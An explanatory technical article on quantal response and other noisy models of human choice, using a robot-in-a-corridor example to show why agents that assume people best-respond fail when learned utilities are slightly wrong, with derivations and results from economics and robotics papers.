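# Noisy models of human choice: quantal response and robustness to errors in a learned model of a person

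## Why an agent should not be certain what a person will do

Noisy models of human choice assign a probability to each action a person might take. Behavioural economists use them to describe how people play games, and engineers use them in robots that share space with pedestrians. In the best-known family, quantal response, better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance of being chosen. An older approach in economics and artificial intelligence predicts that a person will take the best action available. That prediction is easy to compute but often wrong, and an agent that acts on it can do much worse than one that allows for doubt.

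In this literature, an agent is a machine or program that chooses actions to reach a goal. When its result also depends on what a person chooses, it needs to predict that choice. A *learned human model* is a rule, fitted to data, that predicts what a person will do in a given situation. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a small neural network to imitate people playing a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, and then trained an artificial cook to work beside the imitation. Developers of customer-service agents began using language models to play the customer in tests. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes the same practice in training, where an agent can learn to expect the wrong behavior from people if the simulated customer is inaccurate.

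Many human models in economics and robotics have two parts. One is a *utility function*, a number for each option that stands for how much the person wants it. The other is a choice rule that turns those numbers into a prediction. The simplest choice rule is *best response*: the person takes the action with the highest utility, with certainty. The agent then plans on the prediction. For each of its own actions a, it adds up its gain R(a, h) over the person's possible actions h, weighted by their predicted probabilities:

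expected gain of a = Σ P(h) × R(a, h)

The agent picks the action with the largest sum. If it assumes the person will best-respond, it gives one of the person's possible actions probability 1 and the rest 0. The sum then has only one term, and the agent's plan ignores everything else the person might do.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot meets a person head-on in a corridor. The person will pass on the left or on the right, and these words name fixed sides of the corridor, so two parties who both choose left collide. The robot can take either side or stop and wait. Its gains are:

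| Robot's action | Person goes left | Person goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | −10 | +1 |
| Go right | +1 | −10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The robot has learned from earlier encounters that this person's utility is 1.0 for going left and 0.8 for going right, but the true values are the reverse. Using the learned values, a best-response model predicts "left" with probability 1. The robot then calculates its own expected payoff as +1 for going right, 0 for waiting and −10 for going left, so it goes right. The person, who slightly prefers the right, also goes right, and the robot gets −10 instead of the +1 it expected.

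The learned utilities were off by only 0.2 each, and they correctly showed that the person barely cares which side to take. Best response ignores this because it uses only the order of the utilities. It gives the same prediction for 1.0 and 0.8 as for 1.0 and −50, and when two utilities are close, a small error can reverse their order. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulated planning task with no people in it. Noise in one belief sometimes changed the planner's choice of goal at a decision point. The planner ended in a hazard in 35 of 240 runs, and the model's total prediction error did not indicate which runs those would be.

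If the person goes left with probability p, the robot's expected value from going right is p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10. Going right is better than waiting only when p is above 10/11, about 91%. A gap of 0.2 between two utilities does not obviously justify that much confidence.

Real pedestrians do not justify it either. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Go left or right?*, had 64 people in Beijing start from points around a circle and walk to the opposite side, which forced each of them to go around a crowded centre. Over 960 crossings, 68.75% went right. A robot that rounded this up to "people go right" and always took the left would be wrong in 31% of encounters and, at the corridor's prices, would lose about 2.4 per encounter on average, while a robot that always waited would lose nothing. (Walking around a crowd is not the same as meeting a robot, so the percentage should not be carried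 over too literally.)

The corridor example gives each party one choice and no signals, which keeps the arithmetic easy to follow but also leaves out most of what people do to work out how to pass each other. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) tested a wheeled robot that approached participants head-on in a real hallway. Its planner forecasts the person's motion and uses the forecast to choose the robot's movements. In the first study, with 45 participants, people walked more smoothly when the robot's motion showed which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination. A robot can therefore make a person easier to predict by making its own motion easier to read.

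The harm from wrongly expecting perfect play also depends on whether the agent and the person want the same thing. Carroll and colleagues show this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the person's strongest reply and expects 3, but gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent relies on the person to choose the best option for both and expects 8, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 1. Expecting perfect play is therefore a safe error against an opponent in a game of pure conflict, but it can be the worst possible error with a partner. The corridor is much closer to the cooperative case.

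The kitchen experiments by Carroll and colleagues show a similar problem. To keep the computation manageable, one planner assumed that its partner would always take the action that a model trained to imitate people rated most likely. The planner did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but when the model was trained on a different set of human games, the pair often got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the run and earned little or nothing. This was only partly due to the planner's certainty about its partner, because both cooks also acted deterministically in those runs, so neither could break the loop. An imperfect human model was still useful. In a study with 60 users, an agent trained with the imitation model outscored agents trained only with copies of themselves.

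### Overconfidence and how to measure it

The corridor model is *overconfident*, meaning it assigns too much probability to one action. This is a different fault from ranking the wrong action as most likely. A model that assigned left a probability of 55% would have made the same ranking mistake, but the robot would have waited.

Counting correct guesses does not expose a model's overconfidence, and can even reward it. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ten people in a game, six of whom defect while four cooperate. A model that predicts "defect" with certainty has an error rate of 0.40, lower than the 0.48 of a model that predicts the actual 60/40 split.

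*Log loss* corrects for this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the person actually took:

log loss = −log P(action taken)

With natural logarithms, the log loss is 0.11 for a model that assigned 90% probability to the action the person took, 0.69 for one that assigned 50%, and 4.6 for one that assigned 1%. The corridor model assigned "right" a probability of 0, so its loss is infinite, and its average loss is also infinite however good its other predictions are.

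Models built on best response often incur an infinite penalty. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten earlier experiments covering 142 two-player games. The models they tested included Nash equilibrium, in which each player best-responds to the other. In 82% of the games, every equilibrium gave probability 0 to something that at least one participant had done, so they had to add a fitted chance that a player picks an action at random before they could score the theory. Carroll and colleagues needed a similar fix when they used their self-trained agents to predict people. They raised any probability below 0.001 to 0.001 because those agents were so often "confidently-incorrect".

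d'Eon and colleagues think log loss is the wrong tool for reporting how good a model is, and part of their case is this same infinity. Suppose that out of 100 people 1, 19 and 80 choose three different actions. A forecast of 0%, 20% and 80% is excellent, and a forecast of 0%, 100% and 0% is dreadful, yet both score infinity. They recommend the squared distance between predicted and observed frequencies, which in the corridor would give a loss of 2, its maximum. They have no quarrel with log loss for training a model. For an agent that has to act, neither number is quite what matters, since the robot loses 10 in a collision whatever the statistician writes down. But log loss does pick out the error that produced the collision, which was treating a possible action as impossible.

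### Three sources of error

A prediction about a person can fail because the person's choices vary, because the agent has seen too little of the person, or because the agent is using the wrong kind of model. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

People asked the same question twice often answer differently. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) reports an experiment with 91 pairs of lotteries in which participants reversed about 29% of their choices on a second round, although the majority's choice changed in only 4 pairs. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) found that 90% of participants changed an answer when repetitions of a question were far apart, and 71% did so when the same question came three times in a row and they knew it would. Nearly all the switching came on questions where neither option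 was clearly better. This "noise" is not always a mistake. Most of the switchers said afterwards that they had done it on purpose, typically to hedge, and 29% of participants paid a small fee at least once to have a coin decide for them.

When an agent does not know whom it is facing, differences between people add to its uncertainty about what a person will do. The Beijing data include both differences between people and variation in what the same person does. If every walker had gone right with the same 68.75% chance, we would expect only 0.36% of them to go right every time over about 15 crossings each. In fact 5 of the 64 did, nearly 8%, and one person always went left. Most of the others went right on some crossings and left on others. A robot that meets the same people every day could learn who always goes to the same side, but it would still have some uncertainty about the rest however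 long it watched.

An agent may have too little data to predict a person correctly. If a walker goes right 68.75% of the time, there is about an 18% chance that they will go left in most of the first five passes a robot observes. A robot that fitted its utilities to those five passes would rank left above right, which is one way the corridor robot could have got its numbers. After 51 passes, the chance of a misleading majority falls well below 1%, but observations of people are hard to collect. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games for each kitchen layout, split between two models.

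A robot's model of a person is **misspecified** when no setting of its parameters matches how the person really behaves. Suppose the person keeps right when carrying a box and left otherwise, but the robot's model has only one utility for each side and doesn't take boxes into account. A thousand more encounters would make the estimates of those utilities very precise, but the model would still ignore the box. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, a paper on estimating what a predictor does not know, warn that the usual statistical measures of uncertainty fail in this case. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over parameter settings and narrows it as data arrive. If all the settings are wrong, it settles around the best of them, and its stated uncertainty can be much too small.

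Lahlou and colleagues split a model's expected log loss exactly into two parts. The first is the entropy of the person's true behaviour, which is the loss that even a perfect forecaster would have. The second is an excess that measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. For a walker who goes right 68.75% of the time, the entropy is 0.62. A model that predicts an even chance loses 0.69 on average, an excess of only 0.07. A model that gives left a 90% chance loses 1.62, an excess of 1.00. The excess also has two parts. One is misspecification, the gap between the perfect forecaster and the best model of the chosen kind. The other is the gap between that best model and the one the agent fitted, which comes from limited data and computation.

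Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, used experiments to estimate the irreducible part of prediction error. When many people have faced each situation, a lookup table can record the best prediction for each one, and the table's error approximates the irreducible part. They then measured how much of the achievable improvement over a naive guess each theory delivers. A standard theory of how people value gambles reached 95%. The best model they tried of how people imitate random sequences reached 24%, so it missed most of the predictable behaviour. They also note that the irreducible part depends on what the observer measures. For example, a person's behaviour is less random to a robot that can see the box in their arms.

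Misspecification is the most harmful source of uncertainty when an agent trusts its model. In a roundabout scenario, *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) reports a 25% collision rate for a robot that relied fully on its model and met a type of distracted driver the model did not include. Simulated customers are a milder but now more common case. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language-model customers with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave their information too early and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More samples from the same simulation would not have revealed these differences.

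In practice, one noise term often has to cover all three sources. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz (2011), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions*, defend this approach on the grounds that an observer cannot see the many mechanisms behind another agent's choices. A single error parameter therefore treats them all as noise, which produces "non-systematic departures" from rational choice. Sometimes this simplification works well. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), a person walked towards a goal missing from the robot's list, so the person's behavior looked irrational under the robot's model. A robot that kept adjusting the noise level in its model finished several seconds sooner than robots with fixed levels, and came no closer to the person.

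But that defence depends heavily on the errors being non-systematic. Variability may well scatter a person's choices around the best one. A shortage of data, however, biases the whole prediction until more data arrive, and a missing goal or an unseen box can bias it in the same direction at every encounter. People may also change as they get used to the robot. A single number, however well chosen, may not be able to account for all of these effects.

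## Quantal response: better actions are likelier, none is certain

In a *quantal response*, the probability of an action rises with its utility and is never zero. ("Quantal" is an old statistical word for a choice between separate options, as opposed to an amount.) The commonest version is the *logit rule*, which makes the probability of an action h proportional to an exponential of its utility u(h):

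P(h) = exp(λ × u(h)) / Σ exp(λ × u(k))

The sum runs over every action k available to the person. The *rationality parameter* λ, which many robotics papers write as β, controls how strongly utility affects choice. At λ = 0, all actions are equally likely, and as λ goes to infinity, the rule approaches best response.

With two actions, only λ and the gap between the utilities matter. The corridor robot has learned a utility of 1.0 for left and 0.8 for right, so

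P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × λ))

P(left) is 0.60 at λ = 2 and 0.98 at λ = 20. Passing on the right beats waiting only if P(left) is above 10/11, which requires λ above about 11.5. A robot that assumes λ = 2 therefore waits and loses nothing, even though its learned utilities are still in the wrong order. A robot that assumes λ = 20 walks into the person, as the best-response robot did. If the learned utility of going right had been −50, both robots would reasonably have been almost certain that the person would go left. How much caution the logit rule adds depends on λ, and fitting λ is a separate problem.

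### Where the formula comes from

Economists usually derive the logit rule from *random utility*. In this account, the person maximizes, without error, the sum of the utility in the model and a random term that the observer cannot see. The term may represent a slip of judgement or a good reason that the model leaves out, such as a wet patch on the left side of the corridor. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) mentions envy, altruism and differing attitudes to risk among the things the term can represent.

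To get exactly the logit rule, the random terms have to be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Write V(h) for λ × u(h), and let the person take the action with the largest V(h) plus noise. Suppose that action h wins with a total of x. The probability density of that total is exp(V(h) − x) × exp(−exp(V(h) − x)), and each rival k stays below x with probability exp(−exp(V(k) − x)). The noise terms are independent, so we can multiply all of these together:

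exp(V(h) − x) × exp(−S × exp(−x)), where S = Σ exp(V(k)) over all actions, including h

Integrating over every possible x gives exp(V(h)) / S, which is the logit rule.

In this derivation, λ sets the size of the noise on each action, which has a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ in units of utility. At λ = 2 that is 0.64, three times the gap between the walker's two utilities, and at λ = 20 it is 0.064, a third of the gap. Daniel McFadden made models of this kind a standard tool of econometrics in the 1970s, for questions such as which route commuters take. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extended them to games.

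The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had already reached a more general formula in 1959, from an assumption about behaviour alone. Luce's *choice axiom* implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee still does so after juice joins the menu. Now take any option as a yardstick with weight 1, and give every other option a weight equal to its probability divided by the yardstick's. By the axiom these weights are the same on every menu. The probabilities must add up to 1, so each option's probability is its own weight divided by the sum of the weights on the menu. (The axiom runs into trouble when two options are near-duplicates.)

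Luce's axiom doesn't specify how the weights depend on utility. The simplest choice is to use the utilities as weights, which gives the walker a 56% chance of going left. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that this rule fails when a payoff is negative, and that adding a constant to every payoff changes the prediction. Adding 10 to both of the walker's utilities lowers the chance of going left to 50.5%, although nothing about the corridor has changed. Using exp(λ × u) as the weights fixes both problems, and an argument from entropy leads to the same exponential form.

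The exponential form is still sensitive to units. If λ is 0.2 when payoffs are in cents, it has to be 20 when they are in dollars. (Wright and Leyton-Brown print this conversion the wrong way round, but they put all their payoffs into cents before fitting anything, so it does no harm.)

### Are costly mistakes really rarer?

A simpler way to keep a model from being certain is to have it predict the best action most of the time and spread a fixed error rate evenly over the other actions. In a corridor with two options this looks the same as the logit rule, so we add a third option, turning round and going back, with a utility of −1. We set the fixed error rate in the table so that both models give left the same probability.

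| Person's action | Utility | Logit rule, λ = 2 | Fixed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1.0 | 59% | 59% |
| Go right | 0.8 | 40% | 20% |
| Turn back | −1.0 | 1% | 20% |

The fixed error rate ignores how bad an error is. It predicts that one walker in five will turn back, so a robot using it would plan for something that hardly ever happens and underestimate the chance of meeting the person on the right. Wright and Leyton-Brown used an error rate of this kind when evaluating Nash equilibrium's predictions, and well over half of the fitted prediction was uniform noise. They consider this a strong argument against using Nash equilibrium to predict how people play a game the first time they see it.

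The logit rule instead assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Early evidence for this came from experiments on perception. People asked which of two lights is brighter are rarely wrong when the difference is large, but come close to guessing as it approaches zero, as Goeree and colleagues describe in the 2005 paper. The lottery experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva also supports the assumption, since participants changed their answers almost only when neither option was clearly better.

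The effect of raising all the stakes together is less clear. The logit rule predicts much less noise, because multiplying every payoff by 100 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 100. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass it on. A perfectly rational player, reasoning backwards from the last turn, would take at once. Goeree and colleagues report in their 2018 primer that fewer than 10% of people do so in laboratory games. When other experimenters raised the possible winnings to thousands of dollars, people took earlier, as the rule predicts, though taking on the first turn was still not the norm.

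But Laury and Holt, whose 2002 experiment Goeree and colleagues discuss in the 2005 paper, raised payoffs from several dollars to several hundred and found no drop in the variability of choices. A rule with weights of u^λ, which ignores the overall scale of payoffs, fitted their data better. A 25-cent error is unlikely when pennies are at stake but common when hundreds of dollars are. So people do seem to avoid worse mistakes within a given decision, but they may judge how bad a mistake is relative to the stakes. A λ fitted to laboratory choices over small sums could badly overstate how precise the same people would be with larger ones.

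### When everyone is noisy

So far the walker's utilities have been fixed numbers. In a game they depend on what the other players do, so the modeler also has to specify what each player expects of the others. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every player responds noisily and has correct beliefs about how likely the others are to choose each action.

In an example from the 2018 primer, two players each choose between two locations. Location 1 is worth 5/3 minus the probability that the other player also goes there, and location 2 is always worth 0.5. Location 1 is better whatever the other player does, so in the Nash equilibrium both players always choose it. If both instead follow Luce's simple ratio rule, a player who expects the other to choose location 1 half the time values it at 1.17 and chooses it with probability 1.17/1.67, or 70%, so the 50% expectation is wrong. Expecting 70%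 leads to a choice probability of 66%, expecting 66% leads to 67%, and the process settles at two thirds, where the expected and actual probabilities match. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such a point always exists, and that under the logit rule the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes.

This feedback can turn modest noise into a large change in behaviour. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount. Both are paid the lower amount, plus a bonus for the player who named it and minus a penalty for the other. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, so in the Nash equilibrium both name the lowest amount allowed. With some noise, though, the other player may well name a high amount, and naming the lowest amount gives up too much. According to Goeree and colleagues, for some sizes of the bonus the logit equilibrium puts almost all its probability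 near the top of the range.

### Can the equilibrium model fit anything?

By the early 2000s economists had fitted quantal response equilibrium to behaviour in auctions, bargaining and coordination games, often very closely. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2008), Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok examined how informative those fits were. They proved that in any finite simultaneous-move game, any pattern of behaviour that gives every action some probability is a quantal response equilibrium under some noise distribution. The result requires only that the noise be allowed to differ in shape from one action to another, or to be correlated between actions.

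Goeree and colleagues give an example with one person and two options, worth 1 and 2. The better option has no noise. The worse one has noise of +2 with probability 95% and −38 with probability 5%, which averages to zero. The person maximizes utility plus mean-zero noise, as the theory requires, but picks the worse option 95% of the time.

Haile and colleagues say that their theorem "implies no critique" of the equilibrium idea. They object to treating a good fit in a single game, with the noise left unrestricted, as evidence for it. They accept that the logit rule can severely restrict the possible outcomes, although how severely depends on the game. In one three-action game from McKelvey and Palfrey's paper, once λ is above a certain level, the logit equilibrium puts almost no probability on one action. It can then match nearly any split between the other two, as long as the Nash action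 is at least as likely as the alternative, so a close fit in that game is weak evidence for the model.

In reply, Goeree and colleagues restricted the noise. They allow only response rules that meet four conditions:

- every action has some probability
- probabilities change smoothly with payoffs
- an action becomes likelier when its own payoff rises
- a better action is always likelier than a worse one

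Noise that treats all actions alike, as independent Gumbel noise does, meets all four. The example with the 95% noise breaks the last one.

A lopsided version of matching pennies shows that these conditions rule things out. Row chooses up or down while Column chooses left or right, and Row wins 9 at up-left and 1 at down-right. In the Nash equilibrium Row still plays up half the time, because Row's probabilities have to keep Column indifferent and Column's payoffs are the same as in the ordinary game. Under the four conditions Row plays up more than half the time, and Column plays left between a sixth and half of the time. Only 16.7% of all possible pairs of choice probabilities satisfy both. Row also plays up more often as the prize for up-left grows, as laboratory experiments have repeatedly found.

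The reply answers the theorem, but the restricted model sometimes fails when tested. Haile and colleagues note that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey themselves rejected the version with independent, identical noise in one matching-pennies experiment, and could fit the data only after adding a parameter for risk aversion. Researchers also often estimate a new λ for each version of an experiment, and a single λ has predicted behaviour poorly across different games. Haile and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model on several games at once, with limits on how much the noise may change between them.

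### Noise combined with limited reasoning

Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison comes close to that kind of test. They fitted each model to nine tenths of their 142 games, scored its predictions on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with different splits. The data contained 13,863 choices, all from people playing a game once, without learning from earlier rounds.

The main alternative to noise as an explanation of human play is that people think only a few steps ahead. In a *level-k* model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, and a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, each player above level 0 instead best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Neither model makes an error less likely when it would reduce the player's payoff more. Quantal response equilibrium does, but it assumes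 that players correctly judge how likely each of the others' actions is.

Models that assume costlier errors are rarer predicted significantly better on five datasets, while models of limited reasoning predicted better on five others, including the pooled data. The best established model overall was *quantal level-k*, which combines both ideas. Its players reason for zero, one or two steps and respond noisily at each step. On most datasets, no other model predicted significantly better.

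Some of its fitted values were odd. About 32% of the players came out as level 0, a group that many earlier studies had assumed to be negligible. Level-2 players also appeared to think that level-1 players were much noisier than they were, with a λ of 0.05 against an actual 0.16. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that the model was approximating players who respond to a mixture of level-0 and level-1 opponents. When they built that in directly, a model with two parameters, one for noise and one for the average number of steps, predicted slightly better than the original with five. Its λ was about 0.2 for each US cent of payoff. At that value, someone who sees a 10-cent difference between two actions takes the better one 88% of the time.

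Even the best model, which had two parameters, was not accurate. It made a held-out tenth of the data, roughly 1,400 choices, about 10^110 times likelier than uniform guessing did. That averages to about 20% more probability for each action a person took, or 40% instead of 33% in a game with three actions.

Limited reasoning may also matter less to an agent that announces its plan. Players in these experiments had to guess what an opponent would do. A person who has seen the agent's plan has less to guess, so their decision is closer to an ordinary noisy choice.

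### Committing to a plan against a noisy person

Quantal response equilibrium treats both sides as noisy, which suits two people better than a person and a machine that can calculate exactly. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, study the one-sided case. (They cite Haile and colleagues among the experiments that found quantal response to be a good predictor of people. That paper reports no experiment of its own. It mentions the good fits that others had found and then shows why such fits can be uninformative.)

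A precise agent can plan for a person's noisy choices in two ways. In a *quantal Nash* solution, the agent's plan is the best reply to the person's choice probabilities, and those probabilities are the person's noisy response to the plan. In a *quantal Stackelberg* solution, the agent first fixes a plan, called a *commitment*, which the person sees before choosing. The agent picks the commitment with the highest expected gain, accounting for how each one would change the person's probabilities.

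If the person best-responds and the two sides have exactly opposed interests, the two approaches give the agent the same result. Noise separates them. Consider a game in which the person loses whatever the agent gains, and follows the logit rule with λ = 1:

| Agent's action | Person picks A | Person picks B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 |
| Y | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Y is worse for the agent than X whatever the person does, so in the quantal Nash solution the agent always plays X. Picking B would then lower the person's payoff by 10, so they pick it only about once in 22,000 games, and the agent earns almost nothing.

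Suppose the agent instead commits to playing Y 90% of the time. B is now only 1 worse than A for the person, on average, and they pick it in 27% of games. The agent earns about 0.18 per game. It gives up a little by playing Y, but this makes B a small enough mistake for the person to make often. A plan meets the quantal Nash condition only if the agent could not gain by changing it while the person's probabilities stay fixed. This plan fails because, with those probabilities fixed, Y always earns the agent less than another action would. Milec and colleagues note that the best commitment may include actions that are strictly worse in this sense.

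The quantal Nash plan can even do worse than the ordinary Nash plan, which ignores the noise. In one constructed game, it earns 1.6366 against a noisy player, while the ordinary plan earns 1.6438. That difference is tiny, and the quantal plan usually beat the ordinary one in the paper's experiments. It fell further short of the Stackelberg approach, which had the highest gains wherever it could be computed.

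The agent's best commitment is hard to compute. A small change in the agent's plan shifts all of the person's probabilities, so the agent's expected gain can have several peaks. One of their examples has three peaks, with only two actions for the agent and four for the person. They prove that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information, which means that no known method stays fast as the games grow. For large games, they propose a compromise in which the agent trains against an opponent that responds noisily with some probability and perfectly otherwise.

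They tried this on a bidding card game with almost 100 million possible courses of play. The table gives each plan's gain against a noisy opponent, relative to the result when both sides play perfectly. It also gives the plan's *exploitability*, which is how much more than that result a perfect opponent could win against it.

| Plan | Gain against a noisy opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
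| Approximate Nash | 1.191 | 0.115 |
| Quantal Nash | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| Trained on a mixture | 2.412 | 3.849 |

Planning for noise doubled the agent's winnings against a noisy opponent but made it far more vulnerable to a perfect one. The mixture reduced that vulnerability only slightly in this game, though it helped more in smaller games. The noisy opponents were all programs that followed the logit rule exactly, and the planner knew their λ, so these are the gains an agent could hope for if its model of the person had no errors.

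## What noise protects against, and why

An agent that works with people has only a rough estimate of what they want, unlike the planner in that card game, and a common defence of noisy models is that they tolerate errors in this estimate. Several arguments support this. A noisy prediction changes little when the utilities are slightly wrong, and it can lead the agent to hedge. It is also the least committed forecast that fits certain known averages, and it does not rely on the person breaking ties in the agent's favour. These arguments have different premises, some of which often fail.

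### Small errors in utility

Suppose that every learned utility is within δ of the true one. Under the logit rule, the logarithm of a predicted probability is

log P(h) = λ × u(h) − log Σ exp(λ × u(k))

The error in u(h) changes the first term by at most λδ. Errors in the utilities multiply each exponential in the sum by a factor between exp(−λδ) and exp(λδ), so they also change the logarithm of the sum by at most λδ. Together, the two changes shift the log-probability by at most 2λδ.

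In the corridor, the robot's utilities for left and right are each off by 0.2. At λ = 2 the bound is 0.8, so no probability can be wrong by more than a factor of 2.2. The robot gives left a probability of 60%, and the correct utilities would give 40%, a factor of 1.5. At λ = 20 the bound is 8, which allows a factor of almost 3,000. The robot then gives left 98%, and the correct utilities would give 2%, a factor of 55. A best-response model has no bound, since with the same error the robot gives left a probability of 1 when the correct utilities would give 0.

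Computer scientists use the same inequality to protect privacy. *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max* (Smith, 2023) describes a class that votes on a mascot name and then draws the winner at random, with each name's probability proportional to exp(λ × its votes). One voter can change each name's count by at most 1, so no single ballot can change the probability of any result by more than a factor of exp(2λ). An observer who sees the result therefore learns little about how any one person voted. In the corridor example, an error in the learned utilities takes the place of the changed ballot.

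Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, bounds the change in the probabilities themselves. If one action's utility rises slightly and all the others fall by the same amount, that action's probability p grows at a rate of 2λ × p(1 − p). This rate is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals λ/2, so errors of up to δ can move a probability by at most λδ/2. Nair proves that the constant 1/2 can't be reduced, and notes that many earlier papers used 1. At λ = 2 the bound is 0.20 in the corridor, and the actual change is 0.197. At λ = 20 the bound is 2, which rules nothing out because no probability can change by more than 1.

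The logarithmic bound is more useful for rare events. Suppose the robot gives some dangerous action a probability of 1%, again with λ = 2 and δ = 0.2. Nair's bound allows a true probability of up to 21%, while the logarithmic bound limits it to 2.2%.

A prediction can avoid certainty without being smooth. A model with a fixed error rate of 40% also predicts 60/40 in the corridor, but any error that reverses the order of the utilities, however small, swaps the two numbers. Smoothing can also lose information. At λ = 0 the prediction does not depend on the utilities, so errors in them do no harm, but the prediction also makes no use of what the robot learned.

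Both bounds compare one logit prediction with another at the same λ, and neither is evidence that the person follows the logit rule. If the walker always goes right, the robot's predicted 40% chance of going right is 60 percentage points too low, however accurate its utility estimates are.

### When doubt changes the plan

A better prediction helps only if it changes what the agent does. The corridor robot should pass on the right only if P(left) is above 10/11, which means odds of more than 10 to 1. Under the logit rule, the odds are exp(λ × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two utilities. With the learned gap of 0.2, the robot goes only if

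exp(0.2 × λ) > 10, or λ > ln(10) / 0.2 ≈ 11.5

The threshold depends on the loss from a collision and on the gap, as the table shows for a robot that still gains 1 by passing.

| Cost of a collision | Lowest P(left) at which the robot goes | λ needed, gap 0.2 | λ needed, gap 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 91% | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 99% | 23.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 34.5 | 6.9 |

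Making a collision 100 times worse only triples the threshold for λ, from 11.5 to 34.5. The logit probability of a worse option falls exponentially as λ grows, so a modest overestimate of λ can cancel the caution that very high stakes should produce. A robot that assumes λ = 25 would risk a collision with a loss of 100 because of a 0.2 gap in utility.

The threshold also limits the damage from small errors. At λ = 2 and a collision cost of 10, the robot goes right only if the learned gap is above 1.15. If each learned utility may be off by up to 0.2, the true gap is at least 0.75, so the person still prefers the left. In the worst case, a person who follows the logit rule goes left 82% of the time, and the robot loses about 1 per encounter on average. At λ = 20, a learned gap of only 0.12 sends the robot right. The true gap could then be −0.28, so the person may prefer the right, and the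 robot would lose nearly 10 per encounter.

This protection depends on having a safe action to fall back on. Without the option to wait, the robot must choose left or right, and it chooses right whenever P(left) is above one half. With the learned utilities, P(left) is above one half for every λ above 0. A robot using the noisy model would therefore make the same choice as one using the best-response model, even though it would correctly forecast a poor result.

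The robot can also be too cautious. At λ = 2 and a learned gap of 1.0, P(left) is 88%, so the robot waits. If the person always goes left, the robot gives up a gain of 1 at every encounter.

### The least committed forecast

Another argument for the logit rule starts from *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ P(h) × log P(h)

Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose a person chooses probabilities to maximize expected utility plus an entropy bonus:

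Σ P(h) × u(h) + H / λ

As P(h) increases, this total changes at a rate of u(h) − (log P(h) + 1)/λ. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every action, or the person could increase the total by shifting probability from one action to another. Solving for P(h) shows that it is proportional to exp(λ × u(h)), which is the logit rule.

For the walker at λ = 2, always going left scores 1.00 and an even split scores 1.247. The logit probabilities of 60% and 40% score 1.257, slightly more than the even split.

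Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the two-action case in this way but multiplies the entropy by λ, where the formula above uses 1/λ. Hashidate's λ therefore has the opposite effect, with 0 giving best response and infinity giving uniform choice. The walker's λ of 2 would be 0.5 in that notation.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) treats the entropy bonus as a modelling device, so people need not feel it. The bonus lets a learner explain imperfect behaviour as random mistakes. Without it, a single suboptimal step could rule out every sensible account of what the person wants.

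The entropy argument also gives the forecaster a worst-case guarantee. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe a game in which a forecaster states probabilities and an opponent called Nature then picks the true ones. Nature's probabilities must match certain known averages, and the forecaster is scored by expected log loss. Among the forecasts that match those averages, the one with the highest entropy has the smallest worst-case loss.

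The proof is short when the known average is the person's average utility, m. The highest-entropy forecast then has the logit form, and its loss on action h is log Z − λ × u(h), where Z is the sum of exp(λ × u) over all actions. Any behaviour Nature may choose has average utility m, so the expected loss is always log Z − λm. If the forecaster chooses any other forecast, Nature can choose the logit probabilities. Expected log loss is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities, so the other forecast's expected loss is higher than log Z − λm.

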